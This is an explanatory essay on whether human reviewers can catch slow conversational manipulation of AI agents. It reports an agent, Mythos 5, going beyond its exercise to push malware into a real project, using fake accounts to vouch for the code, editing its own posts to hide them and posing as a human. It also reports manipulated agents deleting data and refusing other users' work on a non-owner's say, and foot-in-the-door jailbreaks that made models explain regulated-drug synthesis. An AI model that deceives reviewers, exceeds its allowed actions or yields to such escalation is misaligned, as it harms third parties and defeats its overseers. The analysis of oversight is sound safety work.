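# Can human reviewers catch slow conversational manipulation of an AI agent?

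## What slow manipulation is and what reviewers are asked to do

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write replies. It has tools that let it send email, run commands on a computer or edit files, and it may take dozens of such steps toward a goal without asking anyone for new instructions. The agent's transcript is the full record of the conversation and of its actions. Its baseline is the set of instructions and limits it started with, which come partly from the company that trained the model and partly from the person or organisation that runs the agent.

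An AI agent's errors are harder to reverse than a chatbot's because the agent can act, as Christoph Riedl, a professor of information systems, says in Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can clarify what they meant and try again, but clarifying doesn't undo an action an agent has already taken.

For this reason developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the people who run agents add rules of their own, so an outright request for something forbidden will often fail. The same person may still succeed by asking for something small, then for something slightly larger, until the agent has done what it would have refused at the start. Slow manipulation is steering an agent to a harmful result through many steps, each of which looks acceptable alone. A standard recommendation for preventing it is human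 review, in which a person reads what the agent is doing or has done and intervenes if something is wrong. People who recommend this assume that a reviewer can find a pattern in a transcript that may not show in any single line.

### Persuasion, escalation and drift

An agent can end up far from its baseline in several ways, and a reviewer has to look for different things in each. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe real examples in *Agents of Chaos*. They put six agents on live chat servers in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, messaging and other tools. Each agent had an email account and file storage, and could run commands on its own machine without human approval for individual actions. Each had an owner, who had administrative control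 over it. Everyone else who talked to it was a non-owner.

In gradual persuasion, someone changes bit by bit what the agent treats as true or permitted. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash suggested that they write a "constitution" together, a set of rules for running the chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days when Ash was to behave in particular ways. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Under these rules, it tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server.

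Commitment escalation uses a small concession to obtain a larger one. Another researcher complained to Ash that an email of his had gone missing, rejected each fix it suggested, and accused it of breaching his privacy. Ash apologised. He said he was short of time and asked for a list of recent emails to search through, and Ash gave him the senders and subject lines of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him. He then asked for the text of the emails, and Ash gave him the contents of nine that were unrelated to him.

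Drift is gradual movement of an agent's behaviour away from its instructions, whether or not anyone intends it. To see whether two agents would get stuck in a loop, a researcher told Ash and a second agent to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They went on for about an hour. Without being asked, they also designed a protocol for coordinating their work and the second agent set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely.

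Comparing an agent's behaviour with its baseline is a better test for drift than looking for a hostile user. A reviewer of the email case could look for a user whose requests keep growing, but that would not help much with the constitution, where the chat message only reminded the agent to read the document and follow it. The change was in a file outside the conversation, and a reviewer who never opened that file would see an agent obeying its rules. In the relay between the two agents, the reviewer would find no message in which anyone pushed for the outcome.

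### The foot in the door

Social psychologists call commitment escalation the foot-in-the-door technique. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the founding experiments in 1966 in *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, a caller telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again with a much larger request, to let a team of five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify everything in them. Among the women who had answered the soap questions, 52.8% agreed, compared with 22.2% of those who heard only the large request.

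In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking people to put a big, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Fewer than 17% of people agreed when they had received no earlier request, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. Freedman and Fraser also varied the small request, so that some people signed a petition and some were asked to support a different cause, keeping California beautiful. Just under half of those people accepted the lawn sign, although a different person came to ask.

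Later research found much smaller effects than Freedman and Fraser's gaps of 31 and 59 percentage points. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis of many experiments, found a correlation of .17 between getting the small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of everyone says yes, that is a gap of 17 percentage points between people who got the small request first and people who did not. The technique worked only with a prosocial topic, such as a charity or road safety. The delay between the two requests made no difference. If delay also makes no difference for agents with lasting memory, which nobody has shown, a reviewer who reads only today's conversation could miss an earlier concession that made the agent more likely to agree today.

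*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine that raised further doubts. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. According to the same paper, no later study has matched the effect that Freedman and Fraser reported.

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed the experiments and found support for several processes that affect when the foot-in-the-door technique works, not just the usual explanation that people want to be consistent. After agreeing to something small, people may come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps, feel committed, or conform to what they think others do. A small first request can also make people resist being pushed.

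Among people, the foot-in-the-door technique has a real but weak and unreliable effect. It has so far looked stronger on language models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven classic principles of persuasion, including commitment, on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They used two requests that the model was supposed to refuse: to insult the user, and to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle they wrote one prompt that used it and a matching prompt that did not, and they ran 28,000 conversations in all. Across the seven principles, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%. In the commitment condition, the user first made a milder request of the same kind, which the model granted, and then made the real one. This raised compliance from 18.8% to 100% for the insult and from 0.7% to 100% for the drug request.

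Those figures come from one small model and a few prompts. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects were about ten times the size typical in social science, and that small changes in wording might weaken them. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, the model mostly complied or refused with or without them.

The same group then ran a larger test, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), on three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released the models in 2025. The test covered 126,000 conversations, all about making regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall, and commitment raised it from 47% to 83%. The 36-point gain from commitment is smaller than in the first study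 but still about twice what the 1984 meta-analysis would suggest for people. The models' written reasoning sometimes contained remarks that the user was trying to flatter them, which a reviewer could use wherever the transcript includes that reasoning.

Not every trick that works on people works on models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the reverse technique, in which someone makes an excessive request, gets a refusal, and then asks for less. This made some families of models more likely to comply and others less likely. The commitment experiments by Meincke and colleagues are also much shorter than slow manipulation usually is, with one concession and one target request in a chat with no tools. They show that an earlier concession can change what a model will do next, which is the mechanism at issue, but they don't show how far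 an agent will go over fifty turns.

### An agent under reproach

Shapira and colleagues recorded a longer case in their February 2026 study, again with Ash, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It began with a real mistake by Ash, which had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without asking them. One of them, Alex, told Ash in the public channel that he was extremely upset and felt his privacy had been violated.

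Ash apologised and offered to take out Alex's name or remove the list. Alex rejected the offer, which was the most proportionate remedy, and demanded to see the whole document, which Ash provided. Alex then said that Ash would keep violating people's privacy until it deleted everything it held about the researchers. Ash removed names, email addresses and descriptions of research from its memory files.

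Next Alex asked to inspect the main memory file. Ash refused to show all of it but offered a record of what it had removed. When Alex demanded that it delete the file, Ash offered to do so, then withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex again accused it of lying. A second researcher, Adam, pointed out that Ash still recognised Alex in a private conversation. This had an innocent explanation, since the names were gone from the saved files but still in the current conversation. But Ash had said the record was gone, and the contradiction gave Alex another way to put pressure on it.

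Finally Alex said that his boundary was for Ash to leave the server. Ash agreed and began refusing to help other users. It could not leave, because only an administrator could remove it, and Alex treated each minute it stayed as a new harm. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new addressed it. This went on for over an hour. Then Ash's owner, Chris, told it that this was its server and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately replied that it would stay.

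Most of these steps would not have looked plainly wrong to someone who saw only that step. The apology and the offer to remove a name were good conduct, and showing Alex a document that was already public did no obvious harm. The deletion from memory is borderline. A privacy complaint is a good reason to delete the complainant's details, but Ash deleted information about all the researchers on a non-owner's word. A careful reviewer might have paused there if they knew who Alex was and what the files contained. Only the agreement to leave the server, which came after the deletion, looks plainly wrong on its own, because a non-owner had told the agent to stop doing its job and it had consented.

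Shapira and colleagues similarly write that each of Ash's statements about what it had deleted and what it would delete was "defensible in isolation", though together they formed a pattern that Alex could credibly call dishonest. A reviewer who picked up the transcript late might well have sided with the manipulator, because the agent had done something wrong and had contradicted itself about the repair.

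The case is limited as evidence because Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. They also gave the agents unusually free access to their machines and let several people talk to each one, against OpenClaw's security advice. Pressure also didn't always work. Ash refused to delete its whole memory file, and in other trials it refused to forge the sender of an email however the researcher presented the request.

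### What a reviewer sees, and when

"Human review" covers several jobs. In live approval, a person allows or refuses individual actions before they run. In live watching, a person follows the conversation and the actions as they happen and can interrupt. In after-the-fact review, a person reads a transcript once the agent has acted. In review of flagged cases, a person reads only what software or another person has marked as suspicious.

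| Form of review | What the person sees | When | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | One proposed action, often with little of the conversation around it | Before the action runs | Complete for that action |
| Live watching | The conversation and actions as they arrive | While the agent works | Can interrupt, but cannot recall what has already run |
| After-the-fact review | The whole transcript | Minutes to weeks later | None over the actions in it; can repair damage and change the agent's limits for next time |
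| Review of flagged cases | The selected transcripts or passages | Usually afterwards, sometimes while an action waits | Depends on whether the system holds the action until the person decides |

If Ash's owner had used live approval, he would probably have received a request to edit the memory files, with a privacy complaint as the reason. He would not have received one about leaving the server, because Ash only agreed to leave in a chat message. Ash's refusal to help other people involved no action, so it would not have triggered a request either, unless the owner also had to approve ordinary messages. The reviewer with the most power to prevent harm would therefore have missed the one step that looked wrong on its own.

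Someone watching live would have seen both the consent and the refusals and could have ended the affair with a sentence, as Chris did, but only if they were reading during that hour and remembered how it began. An after-the-fact reviewer has the whole sequence and can compare the latest concession with the first complaint. This is the best view of the four for catching slow manipulation, but it comes too late to save the deleted notes unless somebody kept a copy. Review of flagged cases depends on how the cases are selected, and a filter for dangerous commands may find little in a conversation about hurt feelings and privacy.

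The forms also strain reviewers in different ways. Approving one action after another encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system does without checking it enough. Long periods of watching lead to the vigilance decrement, a decline over time in people's ability to detect rare events. Many organisations could combine the forms, for instance by requiring approval for payments and reading a sample of transcripts each week. When someone recommends human review, it helps to ask which form they mean.

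### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer does any of this. The hit rate is the share of manipulated cases that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 transcripts, of which 20 contain manipulation and 80 do not, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed as fine | Total |
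|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The hit rate is 15 out of 20 manipulated transcripts, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80 harmless transcripts, or 10%. Although the false-alarm rate was only 10%, about a third of the reviewer's flags were wrong, because 8 of the 23 flagged transcripts were harmless.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate are little use separately, because a reviewer can get a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. The reviewer in the table judged 87 of the 100 transcripts correctly, but someone who passed all of them without reading them would have got 80 right.

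A reviewer can also raise the hit rate just by becoming more suspicious. If the same person took a training course and then flagged 18 of the manipulated transcripts and 24 of the harmless ones, the hit rate would rise to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 30%. The course might have taught them to recognize manipulation better, or only to flag more transcripts, and we can't tell which from the hit rate alone.

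Slow manipulation makes it harder to decide what counts as one case. If each action is a case, a reviewer could judge every action in a transcript correctly and still miss the manipulation, because the harm lies in the sequence. A case should therefore be the whole transcript, plus anything outside it that changed the agent's instructions, such as the editable constitution. A test of live review should also record the step at which the reviewer objected. A reviewer who objected before Ash deleted the researchers' details and one who objected only when it agreed to leave the server would both be counted as catching the manipulation, but only the earlier objection would have saved the files.

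## The case that human review is a real defence

People who recommend human review seldom say what share of manipulation reviewers should catch. They argue that someone who manipulates an agent controls much of what the agent reads, but doesn't control a reviewer outside the conversation who can stop the agent. Such a reviewer could miss many cases and still be worth having. The European Union has written a version of this view into law, and security bodies and Microsoft have recommended others, but they don't all give the reviewer the same job.

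### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This wording would probably cover attempts to talk an agent out of its instructions, since such attempts are foreseeable.

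As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. The same duty extends to letting them override or reverse that output and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Watching and interpreting help overseers detect a problem, but the powers to override and halt are useful only to someone who already thinks something is wrong.

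Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. The provider only has to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether aware overseers check more carefully. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, usually decides how many cases each overseer handles and how quickly, and the provider can do little about that.

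For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 does not require a second person for other high-risk systems.

None of this binds anyone yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The date for AI built into products that the EU already regulates is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and that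 providers who meet them will be presumed to comply with the law. Those standards could settle what counts as effective oversight of an agent. Many agents will fall outside Article 14 anyway. For example, an assistant like Ash that sorts email and runs a chat server would probably not count as high-risk.

### What the industry recommends

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). It advises developers to limit a language model's tools and permissions, and to have a person approve high-impact actions before they run. This live approval covers only actions classed as high-impact, so someone who keeps each step small may never trigger a request.

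Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 and intends it to guide development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules matter to a reviewer because a stop order is useless if the agent resists it. But slow manipulation weakens an agent's adherence to its rules, and could weaken its adherence to the shutdown rule too.

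Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed a remedy for this in an October 2026 article on the social network X, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Nadella argues that companies should treat any advanced model as an insider risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He doesn't think models are malicious. Companies already limit what powerful employees can reach and log what they do. Nadella wants the same controls for AI, placed outside the model, along with what he calls an emergency brake, which would always let an authorised person pause the model or shut it down mid-task.

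Ash's hour of trying to leave its own server shows why it matters where an agent's stop control is located. Chris, its owner, stopped Ash with one sentence, but he typed it into the same chat that Alex was using, and it worked because Ash still deferred to him. A control outside the model would also have worked on an agent that no longer listened to him.

But people also need to know when to use a brake, and some of Nadella's other principles are meant to help with that. Every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and audits should not depend on the model under review. He also calls transparent model reasoning "non-negotiable", but says it is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. A reviewer following this advice would have checked Ash's files to see what it had deleted, rather than relying on Ash's contradictory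 account.

### Why a person might catch what an agent misses

These recommendations rest on several claims about what people can do and agents can't. Some are reasons to expect a reviewer to detect manipulation, while others would justify having a reviewer even if that reviewer detected very little of it.

Knowing the purpose and setting of the work may help people detect manipulation. An agent knows its situation mostly through text, which a manipulator can add to or change. The researcher who edited Ash's constitution changed what Ash took to be the rules of the server, but he could not change Chris's memory of why Chris had set it up and who was in charge of it. An owner who reads the transcript can check it partly against what they already know.

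Only reviewers who know the company and its people have this advantage. A contractor who reads transcripts from forty companies doesn't know that Alex is a guest, or that the finance director never asks for payments by chat. They have only the text, and the manipulator wrote some of it. Anyone who recommends human review because reviewers have context should therefore specify who the reviewers are.

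Supporters also argue that people and machines make different mistakes, so a human reviewer will detect some of the manipulation that gets past the agent. The persuasion experiments give this some indirect support. An earlier concession swayed the language models more than it usually sways people, so a message that persuades a model may not persuade a human reader.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Commitment pushes people and models in the same direction, though it pushes models harder, so their mistakes are probably not independent. Reviewers also need to catch the attempts that have already worked on the agent, and whatever made those attempts persuasive to it, such as the real mistake behind Alex's complaint, may also persuade a person. How much a human reader helps depends on how often the person and the agent fail on the same transcripts, which the experiments on persuasion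 did not measure.

A reviewer can also check claims outside the conversation. They can call the person who supposedly made a request, look up whether that person works for the company, or open the file that the agent claims to have deleted. This is the hardest of these advantages for a manipulator to defeat, because nothing written in the chat changes what that person says on the phone. But these checks take time, and nobody will do them for each of several hundred steps, so in practice a reviewer checks when something already seems odd. Outside checks are therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at producing one, and a manipulator whose steps all look ordinary may never face them.

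### Responsibility and deterrence

People can also answer for their decisions. An employer can discipline a reviewer who approves a fraudulent payment, and a court can make the employer pay for the loss, but nobody can discipline an agent or make it pay. This argument is about accountability, so it would hold even if the reviewer never caught anything. Nadella makes the related point that companies remain responsible for what they deploy, whatever assurances the model's provider gives them.

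Supporters sometimes go further and say that people read more carefully when they will have to answer for a decision. That claim about detection needs its own evidence. Accountability could also lead reviewers to keep a tidy record of approvals, which protects them whether or not they read anything.

Review can deter manipulation even when it catches only a minority of cases. Suppose an employee could gain €1,000 by manipulating the company's agent, would lose €10,000 if caught, and has a one in four chance of being caught. The three in four chance of gaining €1,000 is worth €750, and the one in four chance of losing €10,000 costs €2,500. On average the attempt would lose the employee €1,750, so a sensible employee would not try it.

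That result depends on the penalty as much as on the reviewer. The employee must know that somebody reads the transcripts, and the company must be able to identify and punish that employee. A stranger with a disposable account risks nothing and can start again after each failure. Even if reviewers caught three attempts in four, someone who made twenty independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least one through. Deterrence is a good argument for reviewing an agent that only employees can talk to, but a poor one if the public can talk to it too.

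### An agent that put pressure on a person

Supporters of human review can cite a case from the summer of 2026, when a person stopped an AI agent from doing harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

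Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the exercise and found an unrelated project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly concluded that infecting this project would get it into the simulated network, so it submitted a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainer can accept or reject. The change fixed a bug but also contained hidden code that would download malware.

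A 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer publicly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent then altered the code, argued with Demir, and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. It said the malicious part was left over from private testing. Then, posing as a user of the project, the agent vouched for the code from a second account it had also created.

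In *Incident Report*, the programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to post a comment from a second account a few minutes after its own reply, so that the comment would look like independent feedback. It also sent emails under invented names.

Demir later told Reuters that he hadn't realised he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and this confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer closed the request. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

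### How far the incident supports the case

In this incident, the agent tried to manipulate a person. Nobody had talked Mythos 5 into attacking the project. According to AISI, it was trying to complete its task. The incident therefore shows that people can resist pressure, including from a fake crowd, but not that they can read an agent's transcript and notice that someone is manipulating it. Resistance still matters for review, since a manipulated agent may argue with the person who questions it, but it isn't the main skill needed to catch slow manipulation.

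People don't always resist, either. In another case, an agent submitted a faulty patch to Anaconda, a Linux installer, and answered objections with generated justifications until a maintainer merged it.

The AISI case is better evidence for the value of checking outside the conversation. The discussion on GitHub had begun to persuade Demir, but running the code settled whether it was malicious. Code is unusually easy to check this way because a reviewer can run it and see whether it downloads malware. A reviewer could not have used a similar test to determine whether Ash was right to delete its notes on the researchers.

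The person who raised the alarm also had no power to reject the code. AISI's summary credits the maintainer with catching it, but SC Media reports that Demir raised the alarm and the maintainer rejected the code after his warning. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. A second reviewer would help, but the agent had invented a reviewer, so an organisation would have to know that both reviewers are real and reached their views separately.

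Getting caught didn't deter the agent. When Demir challenged it, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. After GitHub suspended an account that agents had used in other runs, Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

AISI's own staff were closer to the position of someone reviewing a manipulated agent, because they were responsible for the runs and had the transcripts. The behaviour began on 25 July, and they found out on the morning of 28 July, when security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Once they knew where to look, they found the pull request quickly and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. For the three days before that, nobody had a reason to look. The delay doesn't show that live watching fails, because AISI had not arranged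 for anyone to watch the runs live.

AISI partly credits human review with limiting the damage. It also warns that some attempts came close to succeeding, and that they were stopped by "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that could be relied on against a more capable agent. It is now restricting internet access in these exercises and adding monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

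## The case that human review is mostly a formality

Critics of human review accept that an alert person can stop an agent, as Demir did. They doubt that people stay alert, or understand enough of what they see, once checking becomes routine. They think adding a reviewer mostly gives an organisation the appearance of control.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about the people who monitor automated factories and aircraft. Designers automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators with whatever couldn't be automated, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. But the operators' skills and knowledge fade without use. People who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, and someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time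 for that.

Monitoring is also very hard to do well. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Gradual failures are especially easy to miss. Bainbridge points out that an automatic control system can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees the trend until it is out of control. An agent can similarly hide a trend by giving a reasonable explanation for each small concession.

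Bainbridge's most pessimistic claim fits manipulated agents less well. She argues that if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, then asking a person to judge the computer's decisions is "an impossible task". That may be true of an agent doing advanced mathematics. But a reviewer doesn't need exceptional judgement to see that a guest shouldn't be able to order an agent off its owner's server, though the order is hard to notice among hundreds of ordinary messages.

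Later critics have extended the argument to AI. Together, they argue that people recommend review without measuring how much reviewers catch, and that reviewers' working conditions keep them from catching much. They also argue that organisations take greater risks with an AI system because a person is reviewing it, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a reviewer who could not have prevented it.

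### A recommendation without a hit rate

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. None required an agency to test whether its overseers could do the job before the agency started using the algorithm. Green argues that the policies depend on abilities that, on the available evidence, people don't have.

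Outside reviewers found a similar gap in a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The safety case addressed whether DeepMind's models were capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own, but it didn't adequately specify what human oversight would consist of in practice, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers also thought it was a weak analogy to compare AI systems to human employees, as Nadella does when he calls models an insider risk. AI systems can work faster and at greater scale, are more likely to all make the same mistake, and may produce more than people can realistically review.

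The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) advises organisations to keep people involved where an agent's mistakes could do significant harm, but adds that this is often impractical and that people tend to trust AI more than they should. The recommendation does not establish how often human reviewers would catch manipulation.

An unmeasured hit rate isn't necessarily low, and even a low one can be worth having. Suppose manipulation would cost a company €500,000 a year and a reviewer costs €60,000. A reviewer who prevented a fifth of the losses would save €100,000, more than they cost, but one who prevented a tenth would save only €50,000, less than they cost. Without a measurement, the company can't tell which of these reviewers it has.

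### How the work wears reviewers down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person supervising an agent is often also the person using it, who wants the task finished but has to keep stopping to approve the next step. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this leads to approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. To check properly, the user would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and exchanges with other software, which arrive faster than anyone can review them.

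So people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is risky if someone is manipulating the agent, because a plan written at the start is weak evidence of what the agent may agree to forty messages later.

People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked an agent less when they were rushed or when little seemed to be at stake. One said they stopped paying attention once they knew the agent was doing a good job. Another said that when they were very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Saving effort this way often makes sense, but slow manipulation starts with harmless steps, so the reviewer has good reasons to relax before the harmful ones come.

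Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made a similar criticism in June 2026. He said people who repeatedly approve or reject an agent's actions do a good job at first, "and then they'll do an okay job", and soon a poor one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that he compared them to nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones. This is an experienced engineer's impression, and he didn't quantify it.

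AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, still recommends that a person approve code written by agents before it goes into production. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers after internal documents linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes. In these reviews, a person makes one decision about a finished change instead of approving each command that went into it. Some of the fatigue Brandwine describes may therefore come from how often organisations ask people to decide.

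Critics of human review suggest ways to improve it, so poor working conditions don't show that it must fail. Bainbridge recommended alarms, better displays and regular practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, reviewing related actions together, and using reviewers who don't benefit from approving the agent's work. Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies more to live watching than to after-the-fact review, because people reading a transcript can set their own pace and stop when they are tired.

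Oversight has sometimes worked. The Parliament Magazine mentions child welfare experts in the UK who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, although the same article says that people are often poor supervisors of AI. Good oversight may also become more expensive because, according to Knowledge at Wharton, it costs more to motivate people to stay vigilant as AI makes fewer errors.

Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while they are still trying to follow what it is doing.

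Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approvals could make future agents harder to review. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired people approve anything that reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, making problems even harder to notice. They present this as a possible feedback loop and offer no experiment showing that it has happened.

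### Whether review encourages riskier use

Green's second objection is that human oversight gives governments "a false sense of security" about faulty algorithms. In one of his examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court expected judges to use their own discretion in interpreting the scores. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, their discretion offers little protection, but it still helps to justify using the program.

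A company could give an agent more tools, or let more people talk to it, because someone is reviewing its actions. If more manipulation attempts then worked on the agent, the increase could cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose 100 attempts a year would work on the agent without a reviewer, and a reviewer stops 20% of them before they do harm. If the company's extra confidence raises the total to 125, the reviewer stops 25 and 100 still get through. In general, if a reviewer stops a share *h* of these attempts, the benefit disappears once their number grows by a fraction of *h*/(1 − *h*). A reviewer who stopped half of them would still be useful unless their number doubled.

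In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports strong evidence that involving a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that it reduces the risks. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants making predictions could get help from an algorithm or an equally accurate human. When they had to accept the answer unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the answer raised this by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their decisions became less accurate.

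That only weakly supports the claim that review encourages riskier deployment. The algorithm and the human were equally accurate, so choosing the algorithm wasn't riskier, and no participant had to decide how much power to give an agent.

Studies of other safety measures offer some indirect support. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman that linked compulsory seatbelts to more aggressive driving, and later research that linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. But drivers and hockey players were changing their own behaviour, and a company deciding what an agent may do could respond differently.

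Organisations may also adopt agents whether or not anyone reviews them. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said people who don't use AI tools will fall behind those who do, and Brandwine says Amazon has to weigh the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind. If companies use agents mainly because of competition, removing the reviewers would leave the same agents running unchecked.

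### Who takes the blame

Supporters of human review say that a person can answer for their decisions in a way that an agent can't. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how this can go wrong when a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

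One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. Misled by other readings, the operators shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. But early headlines focused on human error, with little about the control room's design or the maintenance problems that managers had ignored.

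Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Video showed the safety driver glancing down just before the crash. The local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver. A preliminary investigation later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly and the car's own automatic braking didn't operate in self-driving mode.

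Someone approving an agent's actions could end up in a similar position. If Ash's owner had approved deleting the researchers' details, the log would have recorded his decision, even though the request might have contained nothing about the pressure Alex was applying.

Elish doesn't claim that this happens with every automated system. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the resulting lawsuits were against its manufacturer, not the technicians who operated it. She is also writing about public blame, which may differ from legal liability.

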